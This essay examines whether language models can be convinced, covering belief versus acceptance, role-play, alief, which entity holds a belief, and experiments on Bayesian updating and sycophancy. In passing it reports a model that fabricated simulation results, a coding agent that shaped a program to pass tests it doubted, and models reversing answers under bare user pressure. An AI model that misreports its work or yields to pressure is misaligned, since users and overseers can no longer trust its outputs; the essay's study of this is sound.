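An accountant can *accept* the worst forecast when preparing a budget without believing it. Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, describes acceptance as a policy of using a proposition as a premise when deciding what to do or think. He defines belief as a disposition to feel that the proposition is true when one considers the matter. He also asks whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors believe or what they accept.

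Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who believes, on the evidence, that her client is guilty. She accepts that he is innocent while she tries the case, but not at brunch with her friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen thinks that scientists often accept a theory as a good enough basis for research without believing that it is literally true.

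Soter thinks that accepting something one doesn't believe takes continuous effort. Suppose you believe that a friend will be late for lunch but decide to accept that he will be on time. Whenever your belief is about to affect what you do, you have to notice this, block it, and act on what you have accepted instead. You arrive early and make no backup plans. If you are distracted, you may slip. A parent who decides to accept, in general, that a child isn't lying has a much harder job, because the contrary belief could affect so much of their life together. In principle, someone who did this perfectly could reason and act exactly like a believer, but they would have to "put every piece in place intentionally", which a believer does by default.

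A coding agent might accept a claim without believing it. Suppose its user tells it to treat the tests for a program as correct. It rewrites the program until it passes every test, then adds a note that the fourth test seems to contain a mistake. The agent used the correctness of the tests as a premise for the task, but the note suggests that it didn't believe they were all correct.

In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston lists six things that people who believe something tend to do. They say so when asked, feel that it is so when they consider it, draw conclusions from it, use it as a premise, are surprised if it turns out to be false, and act accordingly. He thinks that people who accept something tend to do all of these except feel that it is so, though perhaps with less confidence. If a machine has no feelings, then, we can't use this list to tell whether it believes something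 or only accepts it. Alston's other main distinction is that people can choose what to accept but not what to believe.

### Role-play and make-believe

A child who pretends that the floor is lava jumps from the sofa to a chair, then walks across the carpet when dinner is ready. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues recommended thinking of chatbots as playing roles. Their reason, quoted in Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), is that we can then use everyday words such as "belief" and "desire" to understand what a chatbot does without "falling into the trap of anthropomorphism".

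Shanahan describes chatbots as role-playing a whole distribution of characters at once, whereas an actor usually plays one. We can picture many speakers who could have produced the conversation so far, with each new line making some of them more likely. The traveller's insistence might then shift the assistant from playing a firm travel agent to playing a timid one, without changing any belief about the museum.

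Shevlin thinks role-play helps explain some of what models say. Anthropic once had a Claude model run a vending machine business, and the model announced that it would deliver goods itself in a blue blazer and a red tie. It couldn't do this, so attributing a belief about its clothes wouldn't help us predict its behaviour.

But Shevlin points out that role-play normally requires an actor with a mind. A character on stage sounds distressed because the actor intends to sound that way and knows how distressed people talk. If a model has no mental states, it is unclear why we can predict its behaviour so well by attributing beliefs and desires to the character. A defender of the role-play view can answer that the model pieces the character together from text written by people who had beliefs and desires. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which players add to a story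 or picture after seeing only a fragment of it. The result usually makes some sense, though nobody planned it. He thinks this comparison suits early models, which often drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a fairly stable character while searching the web and using what they find.

This objection doesn't prove that the assistant believes the museum is open. The assistant may instead have something like a belief that its character would say "open". But then the role-play view would explain one apparent belief by appealing to another.

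Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the *user* pretends. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory starts from the view that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. The user treats the text as a prop in a game of make-believe, much as an actor playing Brutus could use a banana as a dagger. The chatbot doesn't have to intend its text to mean anything, just as the farmer who grew the banana didn't have to intend it as a dagger.

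Mallory uses this idea to reinterpret a story about ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator, had a secretary who had watched him work on the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory thinks this is implausible. If the secretary had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed in a fiction, like someone who cries at the theatre, and wanted some privacy.

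People can learn real facts through make-believe. We can explain where Crotone is by asking someone to imagine Italy as a boot and then saying that Crotone is on its arch. A traveller can learn a museum's opening hours by going along with the fiction that an assistant is telling her about them. On this view, "a notice convinced the assistant" is true only within the game, just as "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true only in the stories.

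Mallory limits the theory to chatbots that existed in 2023 and accepts that some users are deluded. There may be many of them. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. But even if every user were pretending, it wouldn't follow that the assistant has no beliefs. A child can pretend that the family dog is a dragon that fears knights, and the dog may still believe that dinner is coming. Mallory also separates the question of whether a network contains representations from the question of whether its text means anything.

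### Alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word *alief* for an automatic state that can conflict with what a person believes. Her example is a visitor on a glass walkway high above a canyon. The visitor believes the glass will hold, or would never have stepped onto it, but trembles anyway. The visitor *alieves* something like "Very high up! Not safe! Get off!" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gendler also counts implicit biases as aliefs, because they are automatic and don't respond to evidence as beliefs do. Schwitzgebel, one of her critics, would rather call people with such biases in-between believers.

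The surgeon riddle that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss may be an example in a machine. The riddle's wording seems to have triggered the familiar answer, "the boy's mother", even though she had died in the story. If the same model correctly answers that the mother is dead when asked, its answer to the riddle resembles the visitor's trembling, whether or not the model feels any fear.

### Tests that tell them apart

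All these states can lead to the same sentence or plan, so we have to change the circumstances to distinguish them. The table shows what to expect in typical cases.

| State | Does it hold across purposes? | Does it survive higher stakes? | Does it feed unrelated inferences? | Can one drop it at will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | Yes, though the believer may act more cautiously | Yes | No |
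| Acceptance | Not necessarily | Often not | Mostly within the task | Yes |
| Pretence | Only in the game | Not if the stakes are real | Only in the game | Yes |
| Alief | It appears whenever something triggers it | Usually | Rarely | No |

Acceptance can depend on context in a way that belief ordinarily does not. A lawyer may accept her client's innocence only on the days she is in court, but, as Soter remarks, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

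As with the teacher's coach trip, caution alone doesn't show that someone lacks a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but doesn't accept that it is until she has checked it, because a fall would be so serious. The test should therefore measure whether her opinion of the ladder changes, not only whether she climbs it.

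Weizenbaum's secretary illustrates the test of unrelated inferences. People can use facts in a game of make-believe without coming to believe the game's claims. Mallory says that because Baker Street is a real street, we can work out that Holmes lived near Regent's Park. But readers don't look for Holmes in old census records. Some states that look like beliefs also fail this test. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet they may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. Philosophers disagree about whether these people believe what they say.

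The last test needs some adjustment for language models, since a model will usually set aside almost anything if a user asks it to. People can do this too, when they assume something for the sake of argument. The adjusted test is whether the old answer returns when the exercise is over. A model that writes a story in which Paris is in Germany should still place Paris in France when asked outside the story.

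Testing belief by raising the stakes is also harder with models than with people, because researchers usually only describe the stakes, and the model may treat the description as one more scene to act out. A test is more convincing if the model has a real task, such as spending the traveller's money, but the model may still treat the task as part of a story.

### Applying the tests to the museum

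In version (c), an assistant that is only pretending will still advise the traveller not to buy a real ticket for Monday.

When the traveller merely insists, in version (b), the assistant may accept that the museum is open so that it can continue planning. To test this, we could ask it to write a guide to the city for other visitors. If the guide lists Monday as the museum's closing day, the assistant accepted the traveller's claim only for this trip.

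The notice in version (a) could also lead to mere acceptance, if the assistant plans around it while suspecting that it is out of date. If the assistant believes the notice, it should also use the new hours for other purposes, such as predicting that the bus past the museum will be busier on Mondays. If the traveller asks for a backup plan in case the museum is closed, an assistant that believes the notice should provide one and then go back to saying that the museum is open.

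Retraining, in version (d), could produce a belief or something closer to an alief. Suppose the new training text mostly repeats "The museum is open on Mondays". The assistant might learn to say this whenever someone asks about opening hours, and still recommend the market for Monday because "most of the city's museums, including this one, are closed". This would be closer to an alief, because the assistant would have learned a new reflex without changing the rest of its behavior concerning Mondays.

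### Whether "merely functional" is neutral

Suppose the assistant in version (a) passes all these tests. A sceptic might say that it now has a merely functional belief that the museum is open. This sounds like a cautious description, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute:

1. If functionalism is true, a full functional belief is a literal belief.
2. A *merely* functional belief is one that isn't a literal belief.
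3. So anyone who calls a full functional belief "merely functional" is assuming that functionalism is false and that belief requires something more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares belief, as functionalists understand it, with a hard drive. A hard drive can be made of plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it interacts with a computer in the right way. It would be strange to call such a device a merely functional hard drive, as if a real one had to do something else. The term "functional belief", like "quasi-belief", leaves open whether the state is a literal belief, but adding "merely" implies that it is not.

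The sceptic can admit to this assumption and defend it. For some things, functional equivalence isn't enough. A perfect counterfeit banknote buys the same groceries as a real one, but it is still counterfeit because of who printed it. Shevlin gives the mental example of people with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery yet do well on tasks in which most people rotate an imagined object. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. Shevlin thinks that our concept of belief depends less on the underlying mechanism than our concept of imagery does, but a sceptic could disagree. The sceptic can also point out that many philosophers reject functionalism, so it isn't neutral either to say that the assistant literally believes something *because* its state plays the right role.

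Soter's perfect accepter, who reasons and acts like a believer without believing, is compatible with functionalism. She must keep blocking a contrary belief that the believer doesn't have, so their states play different functional roles.

To refute functionalism, the sceptic needs a case in which only a feeling is missing. If Cohen is right that belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, a system that can't feel anything has no beliefs, whatever else it does. Alston thinks this definition is too narrow. He agrees that the feeling is especially important, but thinks belief also involves the other dispositions on his list.

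People who say "merely functional" sometimes mean that the system has only *part* of belief's role. As Shevlin notes, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people find evidence against their beliefs unpleasant, and this is unlikely to be true of language models. If the unpleasantness matters because of what it makes people do, such as looking for excuses to ignore the evidence, this objection is still about function. We then need to know which effects belong to belief's role and whether models show them, and experiments can help with the second question.

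A sceptic who insists that belief requires feeling still has to describe what the notice did to the assistant in version (a). Cohen's "acceptance" doesn't require feeling that something is true, but people choose what to accept, usually for some purpose, and can stop when they like. If the assistant passes the tests, it says "open" because of the notice, relies on that answer whatever it is asked to do, and returns to it after planning for the opposite case. This is much more like believing than like a lawyer's acceptance of her client's innocence.

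## What would hold the belief: weights, conversation or character

Suppose the traveller's notice does convince the assistant that the museum is open on Mondays. The next morning, a second traveller starts a new conversation, asks the same question and gets the old answer, "closed". If the notice convinced anything, it isn't obvious what, because "the assistant" could refer to the model's weights, the computers that run them, the conversation, or the character the model plays in it.

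Being convinced is a change, which narrows the choice among weights, conversation and character. Whatever the notice convinced must exist both when the notice arrives and when the new belief is in place, and it must have changed in between.

### Weights and hardware

The weights don't differ. If they are the believer, no ordinary conversation convinces a language model of anything, and only retraining, as in version (d), can change its beliefs. The weights do encode a tendency to answer "open" after such a notice, but they encoded it before the traveller pasted anything in, so the notice can't have changed it.

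In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report two more of Chalmers's reasons for denying that the model is what we talk to. A model is an abstract function, which needn't be running anywhere. It also behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that no single set of beliefs fits it.

The hardware does run and change, but machines don't correspond one to one with conversations. A single chip works on many conversations at once, and the first step of a conversation may run in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. So the machine that processed the notice may play no part in writing Monday's plan.

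The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that no single partner persists through a conversation with a language model. He says that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event" and that only the text connects one step to the next (quoted in Keeling and Street, 2026, *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*). He calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, nothing lasts long enough to be convinced by the notice.

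### Chalmers on conversation threads

Chalmers thinks that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. One such entity would be a *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. (Smolin and Wilder use "instance" for a model's weights together with one particular text in the context window. In that sense, every new message creates a new instance, so a change of mind needs a series of them.)

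But companies sometimes switch models during a conversation, for example to pass a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. The user carries on as if talking to the same assistant. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation history of the one before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers's description of this link as "roughly a 'memory' relation".

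Chalmers compares threads with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. The work self, or "innie", and the home self, or "outie", share a body. Chalmers leans towards the view that memory and other psychological connections make someone the same person over time, which would make the innie and outie two people. If a colleague convinces an innie of something on Monday, the outie doesn't know about it that evening, but the innie is still convinced on Tuesday. A thread can resume in the same way, so if the first traveller reopens the old conversation a week later, the notice is still in it and the assistant will probably still say "open".

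Beckmann and Butlin object that a thread can contain more than one mind. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers at every layer and uses them when it processes later tokens. These links between tokens carry much more information than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links. Some carry something like a plan. When researchers had Claude write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the line towards that word.

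These links are a good answer to Birch, because successive steps share much more than a text. But a different model that takes over after the words "His hunger" can't use the stored numbers. It has to reread the transcript and compute its own, and it might finish the line with "habit". If the same model moves to another server, it can recreate almost exactly the same states by rereading the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

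Now suppose a new model takes over just after the assistant has accepted the notice. The transcript contains both the notice and the assistant's statement that "the museum is open". The new model may output "open" because of the notice, or only for consistency with that statement. For a representationalist, the first model's belief has ended and the second model has formed its own, perhaps for a different reason. An interpretationist can say that one belief continued if attributing the same beliefs and desires to the assistant still predicts what it does. Whether a thread can be a believer therefore depends partly on what belief is.

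Congdon extends the problem to a developer who alternates between two models at every token, and he expects that the result would still read coherently. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. A believer that lasted for one token could never be convinced, because it would be gone before the argument ended. But the possibility of splitting a conversation this way doesn't show that ordinary conversations, in which one model builds on its own stored states, are also split.

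### Goldstein's agents and the branching experiment

In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Simon Goldstein says that each conversation is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs for a whole model, and that we should attribute beliefs to agents "roughly individuated by the conversation". In his view, these beliefs are as real as tectonic plates, because beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as plates exist if the best theory of geology does.

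On this view, the second traveller meets a new agent that has never seen the notice, so the agent is not relapsing when it answers "closed". Likewise, retraining in version (d) gives later agents a different starting belief without any agent changing its mind.

One objection is that agents with the same weights have much in common. The agents in a million conversations with one model will nearly all say that Paris is in France, and a good theory of their behaviour should presumably explain why. Goldstein could answer that the agents are alike because they share an origin, as siblings may share opinions they learned at home. Researchers can measure how much the agents have in common.

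Smolin and Wilder did this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each of their three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments). For each case, they told the model to reason about the unknown fact, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without telling it to settle on a number. The choice of tokens involves chance, so five separate runs produced five different passages of reasoning. They then continued from each passage several times, independently, and asked for a probability each time, which gave 750 reports per model in each domain.

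If the passage made no difference, reports that followed the same passage would be no more alike than reports that followed different ones. To measure the difference, Smolin and Wilder used the intraclass correlation, which is

*B* / (*B* + *W*),

where *B* is the variance between passages and *W* is the variance among reports that follow the same passage. Suppose the averages for the five passages have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the reports after any one passage also have a standard deviation of 8. The correlation is then 64 / (64 + 64), or 0.5. The real figures were typically about 0.5 as well, so the shared passage explained about half the variation in a model's reports on the same case.

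The figure covers only the variation *within* a case, so it doesn't mean that half of a belief belongs to the weights and half to the conversation. If all the reports on one patient fall between 18% and 24%, the passage explains half of a small spread, and the instances still largely agree.

A second test shows the agreement more directly. Smolin and Wilder repeated their main experiment after each passage, using some of a model's answers to predict the others. Answers that followed the same passage were generally better predictors, sometimes much better, than answers that followed a different passage on the same case, though those usually still helped somewhat.

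Predicting what a model will do therefore requires knowing both its weights and what has happened in the conversation. That fits Goldstein's view if the agents start out very similar and then diverge. But the models wrote these passages themselves, and nobody argued with them or showed them new evidence. The experiment shows that instances can come to differ in what they seem to believe, which is necessary for convincing one and not the others.

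### Characters within and across conversations

The assistant's character can also change during a conversation, a difficulty that Goldstein's word "roughly" allows for. Beckmann and Butlin use *persona* for a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with its own beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is one example. Another is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious being that many users report discovering in a chatbot.

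Christina Lu and colleagues used a conversation to gradually lead the model Qwen 3 32B into behaving like Aura, and its activations moved steadily away from those typical of the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin then took a finished conversation of this kind and altered the stored numbers for the model's own past words, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. This preliminary result suggests that a character persists partly through the model's internal states, not only through the transcript.

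They use such findings to add two candidates. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so if the assistant turns into Aura, a new mind replaces the first.

This would matter a great deal for persuasion. Suppose a user spends an hour flattering a model and talking of friendship, until the model agrees that the Earth is flat. If the pressure has replaced the assistant with a persona that never rejected the claim, then nobody has changed their mind, because the assistant itself never accepted it.

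But the successor would start with access to everything the assistant had read and apparently believed. Beckmann and Butlin admit this is a real problem for the view. They compare the case to that of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we ordinarily think he was the same man after the accident.

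On the *model-persona* view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce the model's behaviour whenever a certain persona is active, regardless of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer's captors upload his mind, run several copies at once and wipe their memories every day, yet all the copies are recognisably him.

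If this is right, the first and second travellers are talking to the same mind, and that mind can believe in one conversation that the museum is open while believing in another that it is closed. Beckmann and Butlin reply that it is no stranger for separate branches of a mind to disagree than for a person to believe different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind can usually remember her old view and compare the reasons, while the branches have no contact with each other. It would be misleading to say that the notice convinced the whole mind when it reached only one branch.

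A familiar character is also a poor guide to who has heard an argument. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that a new conversation can show Claude's recognisable manner immediately without inheriting anything from the last one. A conversation can also continue after the familiar manner disappears.

We also can't settle the matter by asking the model. Loi describes experiments by Raymond Douglas and colleagues on whether models can take up different ideas of what they are, including the weights, the instance and the character. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to use "I" for their weights, their instance, their model family, a goal or a preference, each with its own conditions for survival. If training can produce any of these answers, the answer a model gives is weak evidence that it is right.

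### An amnesiac, an agency and an actor

Rosa has amnesia that prevents her from forming lasting memories. At ten o'clock, a friend shows her the museum's notice. Rosa studies it, says she was wrong about Mondays and puts on her coat. By noon she has forgotten this and says the museum is closed. Most people would say the notice convinced her and she then forgot.

The assistant is like Rosa only if both travellers meet the same believer. If each thread is a separate believer, the second traveller's assistant hasn't forgotten anything. It is more like another clerk at the same travel agency who hasn't seen the notice.

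The agency itself is a better comparison for the model as a whole. The agency changes its view when the manager corrects the handbook that every clerk uses, but not when one clerk reads the notice, changes her mind and tells nobody. Retraining a language model is like correcting the handbook, while most conversations with it are like that one clerk reading the notice.

An actor raises the different question of whether someone behind the character holds the belief. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons & Dragons, with Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. If Cadenza talks the Queen into sparing a prisoner, we can explain the whole scene by what Roberta and Callum believe and want, including their wish to keep the game going, so we don't need to count the Queen as another believer.

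Keeling and Street argue that the beliefs of a chatbot's character best explain what it says, because the underlying model doesn't behave like someone with a psychology of its own outside its usual conversations. They locate the character in the exchange between the user and the model, so it can survive a change of model, much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives as different men take over the name.

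They argue only that this is plausible for anyone who accepts interpretationism. One problem is that the user helps to create the character. A novelist who decides that the detective now suspects the butler has rewritten the detective without convincing him. Similarly, if the traveller's insistence partly makes the assistant into someone who thinks the museum is open, it is hard to tell whether the traveller has convinced the character or rewritten it.

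The main candidates give different accounts of the second traveller's "closed":

| Believer | Did the notice change its belief? | Why the second traveller hears "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | The belief never changed. |
| A conversation thread | Yes | This is another believer, who hasn't seen the notice. |
| A persona within one conversation | Yes, if the same persona lasted throughout | This is another believer with a similar character. |
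| A persona across conversations | Only in one branch | This is another branch of the same mind. |

### What lasting memory changes

If a chatbot's software saves the note "The museum is open on Mondays, according to its own notice", the first traveller can get the new answer in a new conversation, but a second traveller with a separate account won't.

A sceptic may say that this is only an appearance of memory. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), "A persona can persist because infrastructure remembers it", and the process that generates the text neither creates nor maintains that memory. But people rely on outside records too. In 1998 Chalmers and Andy Clark imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argued that Otto believes the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even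 before he looks up the address. If they are right, a note stored outside the network can still be part of what an assistant believes, provided it has the right role. A note that the software rarely retrieves, or that the model ignores, doesn't have that role.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) hold in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that an agent continues an earlier one if it treats the earlier one's experiences and commitments as its own past and uses them in its decisions. On this account, an assistant with the right notes can continue from one conversation to the next, and even from one model to another, although a new model may use the same notes differently. How the memories got there makes no difference, so an assistant that starts with a fictional history has that history as part of its self.

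This account is incomplete for conviction, which does depend on history. Suppose a developer writes a false note into the file: "Yesterday a traveller showed me the museum's notice, and I changed my mind." The assistant now says "open", gives the notice as its reason and treats the episode as its own past. By Yoshizawa and Kanai's standard, it continues an agent that read the notice. But there was no notice, and nobody convinced it yesterday. At most, the false note convinces it today, if it takes the note as evidence.

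An honest note can also leave out the reason for a belief, for example if it says only "The museum is open on Mondays". The assistant may still believe this in the next conversation, just as people often keep beliefs after forgetting how they learned them. But if someone points out that the notice was five years old, the assistant can't tell that its belief came from that notice. If the note includes the source, the assistant can change its answer when the source turns out to be unreliable.

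### Persuasion that ends with the conversation

Without saved notes, the new belief has no effect outside its conversation. This may not make it too short-lived to be conviction, even though beliefs are supposed to be relatively stable, because Rosa's case suggests that a belief can be stable in the relevant way without lasting long. Between ten o'clock and noon she would have defended her view, acted on it, and given it up if the notice had proved to be a fake. If the assistant's state plays the same role for forty messages, the end of the conversation doesn't show that it never played that role.

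A change that disappears *within* the conversation is more worrying. If the assistant accepts the notice and then says "closed" two messages later, with no new evidence, the notice may never have produced a stable belief.

In practice, how long the change lasts can matter more than whether we call it persuasion. The first traveller needs the assistant to keep using the new opening hours only until it has booked the ticket. A museum director who wants the chatbot to tell every visitor that the museum is open gains almost nothing by winning an argument with it, and would do better to correct the website it searches.

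## Whether models change their answers for reasons or under pressure

If a conversation can convince a model of something, even briefly, the model's answers should depend on the reasons people offer and not on how hard they push. Many experiments record only that an answer changed, which is enough to show that the model was influenced. To test whether it was convinced, researchers have to compare how it responds to strong reasons, weak reasons, and insistence without reasons.

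### How far a reason should move a belief

Suppose the assistant is 80% confident that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the traveller reports seeing a queue outside it this Monday. If the museum opens on Mondays, there is a queue on 80% of them. If it doesn't, there is a queue on only 20%, when a walking tour meets on the steps. The queue is therefore four times likelier if the assistant is wrong. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

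odds after = odds before × P(evidence | belief is true) / P(evidence | belief is false)

Confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, gives odds of 1 to 1, so the assistant's confidence should fall to 50%.

A bare "are you sure?" should usually change the assistant's confidence much less, because it is evidence of a mistake to the extent that the person is more likely to ask it when the answer is wrong. If the traveller asks it after every answer, right or wrong, it carries no information and the assistant should stay at 80%. If the traveller asks it after 50% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, confidence should fall to 76%. If a local guide asks it after 60% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones, confidence should fall to 25%, even though she hasn't given any argument.

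When someone proposes a different answer, we also need to know how often they are right and what kinds of mistake they make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Bayesian rule for a source that is right with probability *r*. The chance that it proposes answer *v* when the truth is *y* is

*r* if *v* = *y*, and (1 − *r*) · ν(*v* | *y*) otherwise,

where ν describes how the source's mistakes are spread over the wrong answers. Multiplying each answer's earlier probability by this chance, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the new probabilities.

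For example, suppose a model answers a quiz question with four options. It gives 80% to A, 10% to B and 5% each to C and D. Then a source says B. If the source's mistakes fall equally on all the wrong options, the model's confidence should change like this:

| How often the source is right | New confidence in A | New confidence in B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 22% | 75% |

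A source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions does no better than chance, so the model should ignore it. One that is right half the time should lower the model's confidence but not change its answer.

A model's answer is a crude measure of belief because confidence can fall from 95% to 55% without changing the answer, while a drop from 51% to 49% reverses it. Experiments that count reversals can therefore miss large changes of belief and exaggerate small ones.

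### Tests against Bayes' rule

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models can make such calculations at all, using worlds of fictional proteins. Each world had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received a starting probability for each class and the chances of every experimental result. It then received some results and had to calculate how likely each class now was.

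They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p* · ln(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the probability that Bayes' rule gives to a class, *q* is the model's probability, and the sum is over all the classes. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. If Bayes' rule gives two classes 50% each and the model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they did badly. The newer ones often picked the most likely protein but were much too confident or not confident enough. Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, their answers were almost exact and their mistakes were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version, the probabilities could only be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this but couldn't run a simulation, and it reported made-up results from one. When the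 researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answers.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities were consistent. Someone who gives 60% to one of two exclusive outcomes and 50% to the other should be willing to pay 60 cents and 50 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if their outcome occurs. They would spend $1.10 and get back at most a dollar. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, most models gave probabilities that would guarantee such a loss in over half of the cases. When they asked within a single conversation, this happened in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. The difference fits Goldstein's view that each conversation has its own believer, but a model that can see its earlier answers can also choose later ones to match.

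Other tests have had mixed results. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chacha Chen and colleagues found that models' conclusions didn't consistently match what followed from the models' own starting probabilities and estimates of the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. In *BayesBench* (2026), Jiang and Efroni gave seven models evidence over several turns. The larger ones were better at inferring a hidden fact, and sometimes matched Bayes' rule, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model combined evidence about as well as people had in an earlier experiment, although the order of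 the questions affected the models more.

People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly either, so the models' mistakes don't show that they can't be convinced. Success at these tests is also limited evidence that they can, because Filbry and colleagues supplied all the probabilities, whereas someone in an argument has to judge how strong a reason is. A model that does well on the tests might also still give way to an angry user.

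### Bare doubt and flat contradiction

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) reported how often models change their answers when the user gives no reason. Six models read 200 hotel reviews and judged whether each was written by a real guest or made up. The user then either asked whether the model was sure or said that it was wrong and the opposite was true.

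| Model | Right at first | Changed after a neutral question | Changed after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.5% | 8.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 9.5% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.0% | 7.5% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.5% | 11.0% | 34.0% |

The experiment was meant to imitate an AI agent that gets feedback while it works, but the models had no tools and no task beyond the reviews. Developers have since replaced all six models.

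Jittham says the neutral question carries no information. That is true in the experiment, because the user asked it after every answer. But the models did not have that information, and in ordinary conversation people probably ask the question more often when they have spotted a mistake.

The task also makes reversals easy. People are only slightly better than chance at telling real reviews from fake ones, and DeepSeek V3 was barely better than chance. A model that is 55% confident in an answer should change it when someone who is right 60% of the time disagrees, because its confidence in that answer should fall to 45%. Some of these reversals may therefore have been reasonable responses to weak evidence.

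Accuracy fell in all six models after the contradictions, by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Jittham reports that 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, about twice the reported fall.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, isolated the effect of how certain the user sounds. They took moral dilemmas, debate questions and pairs of answers to compare, and added a sentence in favour of one answer or its opposite. The sentence contained no argument. It only expressed the user's view as possible, probable or certain. Their score is

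*S* = log₁₀(*P*₊ / *P*₋),

where *P*₊ is how often the model gives a certain answer when the user leans towards it, and *P*₋ is how often it gives that answer when the user leans away. (They add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If a model says "yes" 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, *S* is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3.

Most scores were positive, and they generally rose with the user's certainty. On the moral dilemmas, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, so it was over three times as likely to give an answer when the user favoured it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about a third more likely. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less likely to give an answer when the user favoured it.

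Bhalla and Gligorić attribute these shifts to social pressure, because the user has added no evidence. But a person's certainty can be evidence, if people who say they are certain are right more often than people who say "maybe". It is weak evidence about a stranger's moral dilemma, and shouldn't triple the chance that a model gives a particular answer. The strongest effects also came from instructions to *consider* that something was so. A model could interpret these as instructions to assume the claim, which would make its answer more like acceptance than belief. The models had to answer in a single token, so they couldn't write out any reasoning first.

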